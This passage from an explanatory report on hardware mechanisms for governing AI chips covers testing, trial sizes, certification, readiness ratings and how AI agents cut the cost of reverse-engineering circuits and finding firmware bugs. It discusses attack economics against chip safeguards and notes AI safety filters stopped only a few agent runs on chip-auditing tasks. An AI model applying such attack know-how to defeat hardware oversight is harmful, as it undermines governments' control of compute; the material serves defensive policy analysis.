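|---|---|---|
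| Security requirements | What must the mechanism do, in terms that someone can test? | Whether the design does it |
| Formal verification of small critical parts | Does the design obey a stated property for every possible input? | Attacks that make the circuit behave differently from its design |
| Prototype | Can engineers build it, and how much speed, power and space does it cost? | How well it resists skilled attackers |
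| Independent red-teaming with physical access | What does it cost to break? | What a richer or more patient attacker could do |
| Certification | Does this version meet a published standard? | Threats that the standard omits |
| Field trial | Does it work with real owners, networks and repairs? | Very rare failures |
| Incident response | Who does what after somebody breaks it? | Whether they will act in time |

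For the off-switch, it would be useful to prove that a block's usage allowance rises only when the block has just received a licence with a valid signature for its current nonce. A proof can cover all 2<sup>128</sup> nonces, which are too many to test. Tashdid and colleagues note that such a proof holds "under the stated assumptions", one of which is usually that the circuit works as designed. An attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage breaks that assumption, so engineers also need a physical prototype to attack.

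Neither Petrie's off-switch nor flexHEG has reached this stage, according to Ansari.

A red team is a group hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. For a HEM, the team needs several chips that it may destroy, as well as the design documents, since a state could probably steal them. The earlier formulas used assumed attack costs, and the team's spending provides evidence about the real ones. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the cost, but a failed one is less informative, because a team that gives up after spending $2 million has shown little about what an adversary could do with $100 million.

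Ansari describes a proposed four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level includes surprise inspections and destructive testing of hardware samples. The scheme's designers say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a government that wants such testing will have to pay for laboratories and trained staff as well as the chips.

### How large a trial has to be

Small trials can show that a mechanism works at all, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails. Suppose BIS wants to detect a diverted shipment with 90 per cent probability. If the true rate were only 90 per cent, the chance of catching *n* test shipments in a row would be 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 29. A hired team would have to divert 29 test shipments and get caught every time before BIS could be 95 per cent confident of meeting the goal. If one shipment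 escaped, BIS would need to catch 45 out of 46. Even then, the result would apply only to the tricks the team had tried.

False shutdowns are much harder to measure. The limit in an earlier example was one a year across 100,000 chips, or one per 36.5 million chip-days. If a trial runs for *D* chip-days without a false shutdown, the true rate is below about 3/*D* with 95 per cent confidence, assuming failures are independent. Showing that a mechanism meets the limit would therefore take about 110 million chip-days, or three years with all 100,000 chips.

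A trial of 1,000 chips for 30 days would show only that the rate of false shutdowns is below one in 10,000 chip-days. In the full cluster, that could still mean ten false shutdowns a day. Engineers can speed up testing by deliberately exposing chips to heat, vibration and unstable power, but they have to guess how the results apply to normal use. It would be sensible to run a new mechanism in a mode that only records when it would have stopped a chip, and to let it stop chips once the record is long enough.

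### What a certificate covers

Two existing schemes could certify parts of a HEM. One is FIPS 140-3, a US standard under which an accredited laboratory tests a cryptographic device against fixed requirements at one of four levels. This testing could show that a chip stores its private key properly, but not that the meter counts correctly, because the standard isn't meant to test metering.

Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, is more flexible. The maker writes a document that lists the threats, the assumptions and the product's security functions, and a laboratory checks the product against it. The certificate is therefore only as broad as the maker's threat model. A product can be certified even if its maker assumes that nobody hostile will touch it. The scheme's assurance levels, from 1 to 7, mainly describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, so a high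 level does not make up for a threat the maker left out.

Groups of buyers can write a protection profile, which is a shared set of requirements for a type of product. Governments could write one for HEMs that names the owner as an adversary with physical access. This would stop each chip company from choosing an adversary that is easier to defend against. A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, so the verifier needs a rule for what happens when an urgent firmware update replaces that version.

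### How ready the mechanisms are

A regulator who needs a mechanism next year cannot use one that is secure only on paper. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from the one engineers use for new technology.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
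| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, flexHEG, off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that several parties must approve with digital signatures |

Several mechanisms have two ratings, because a simple version is closer to use than a secure one. Ansari's summary puts eight mechanisms in the top category, at least in their simplest form, and none of the eight is a security feature in the chip. A government that wanted to act immediately would rely on records, electricity meters and inspectors.

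The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and Ansari warns that secret work inside chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. The ratings can also go out of date, as when Ansari rated software location checks as near-term in April 2026 and Nvidia's tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by the end of November.

On-chip metering is much less developed. Ansari repeats a timetable for developing meters and bringing them into wide use that adds up to between 5.5 and 8 years. If work began in January 2027, meters would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari thinks chipmaking could become too dispersed for such rules by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. In the pessimistic case even the fastest schedule is slightly too slow, though all of these dates are very rough.

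Ansari concludes that governments should fund the research but not pass laws that treat unfinished mechanisms as if they already existed. Unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. The feasibility clause in the Chip Security Act avoids this problem, but "feasible" may mean something quite weak.

### Whether the rule is worth enforcing

Even a fully tested mechanism could enforce a bad rule, such as an outdated training threshold.

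A rule can also do harm when it works as intended. In work that Ansari quotes, the compute governance researcher Lennart Heim and two co-authors warn that "intrusive compute governance measures risk infringing on civil liberties", and that central control over computing power could entrench those who are already powerful. Better security does not answer this objection, because an off-switch that nobody can bypass gives more power to whoever issues the licences.

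*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* warns against relying on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values, and against the lack of democratic oversight that can result. It adds that some questions, such as which countries take part in decisions about AI, mostly need non-technical answers.

O'Gara and colleagues, however, argue that reliable monitoring could make wider export bans unnecessary, because a government that knows where chips are has less reason to ban sales to whole countries. They admit that a government might need extremely high confidence before it relaxed existing controls. They also think that research should give policymakers tools and leave them to decide whether to use them. That division of labour is reasonable, provided that nobody treats a working mechanism as a reason to adopt the rule it enforces.

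The same decision should take cost into account. By the earlier estimate, encrypting links between chips might take 3 per cent of an H100's computing power. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that equals the computing power of 3,000 chips, or $90 million at an illustrative $30,000 each. The owner would also have to pay for repairs, false alarms and staff. Ansari leaves chip area, power use and manufacturing complexity out of the ratings, so a mechanism with a good rating could still be too expensive.

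Other countries also have to accept the mechanism. Comparisons with the IAEA can be misleading because the agency works with the consent of the states it inspects and, as Ansari notes, cannot switch off their nuclear facilities remotely. Countries that import chips may see an American off-switch as protectionism. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might help, but Ansari found no detailed design for this. A threat model can include the risk that one keyholder abuses the switch, but it cannot settle whether Brazil or India would buy chips that contain it, which is a question for negotiators.

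### AI tools and the cost of an attack

In 2026, AI agents became much better at understanding circuits designed by others. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the layout of a small accelerator of about 1,900 logic gates, with every internal name removed. In under ten minutes, the agent produced a readable design that matched the original's outputs in more than 250,000 simulated cycles.

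*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) tested AI models on lists of gates and connections. Its system recovered a compact, provably equivalent design in 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit. Simply giving the model the whole list worked in six. With a low-cost model, the median cost was under one dollar.

An earlier version of the system succeeded in one of two attempts on a circuit with 20,794 gates. One of Petrie's security blocks would have about half as many, roughly 10,000. Understanding a block could help an attacker search for a design flaw, though it would not be enough to forge a licence. It could also help an inspector search for a back door, so Petrie's plan to take sample chips apart now looks more practical.

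These results are limited because both teams started with computer files, whereas an attacker who has only a chip must first photograph its layers. The circuits were also tiny compared with an H100, and the agents in Zhou and colleagues' main trials often failed. Neither study makes it cheaper to edit thousands of circuits by hand.

The research that an attacker does once is getting cheaper, while the cost of laboratory work on each chip may hardly change. In the earlier break-even example, if the research cost fell from $100 million to $10 million, the number of chips needed for a profit would fall from 4,000 to 400. This strengthens the case for making each chip expensive to unlock.

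Defences that only make a circuit confusing look weakest. Rearranging a circuit without changing its function did not prevent recovery of the original design in tests by Efe and colleagues. It made no measurable difference in tests by Zhou and colleagues, though they had only a few runs of each kind. Unknown keys and disguised gates did stop the Efe team's system from proving that it had recovered the original design. AI companies' safety filters stopped 7 of 44 runs by one agent on the chip-auditing tasks, too few to count as a defence.

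Methods for finding flaws are also improving. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using AI agents to find vulnerabilities in operating-system kernels, firmware and Windows drivers, and reports that they work best in a structured, multi-step process. MacDonald and colleagues tested their system on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware. It found 10 with the Gemini 3.8 Flash model and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

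Scans still missed half the bugs, so a clean scan is weak evidence that code is safe. A better model may also find more problems in unchanged code. Even repeating a scan with the same model helps, since 16 of the 25 issues found across five runs with Flash each appeared in only one run.

### When to revise a threat model

An annual review is too slow if attack costs can change within months. Some events should lead to a review straight away:

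- Somebody publishes an attack or a tool that makes a listed attack much cheaper.
- The chip, its firmware or one of its suppliers changes.
- The rule gains a new consequence, such as shutting down chips that fail a location check.
- The price of smuggled chips rises sharply, which makes attacks more profitable.
- Investigators find that smugglers have started to tamper with chips instead of only moving them.
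- A vendor excludes an attack that the verifier had assumed it covered.

Each estimate in the threat model should have a date and a reason, so that reviewers can see which estimates an event affects. For code, much of the review can be automatic. The system that MacDonald and colleagues built now checks proposed changes in three root-of-trust projects, and scanned more than 800 of them in four months.

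Revising the threat model cannot repair hardware that owners have already bought, so designers should run the best available flaw-finding tools before manufacture, while they can still change the circuits and the permanent start-up code. For each permanent part, the threat model should also record what the verifier will do if somebody breaks it later. The verifier may have to choose between inspecting the affected chips more often and treating them as unmonitored until their owners replace them.
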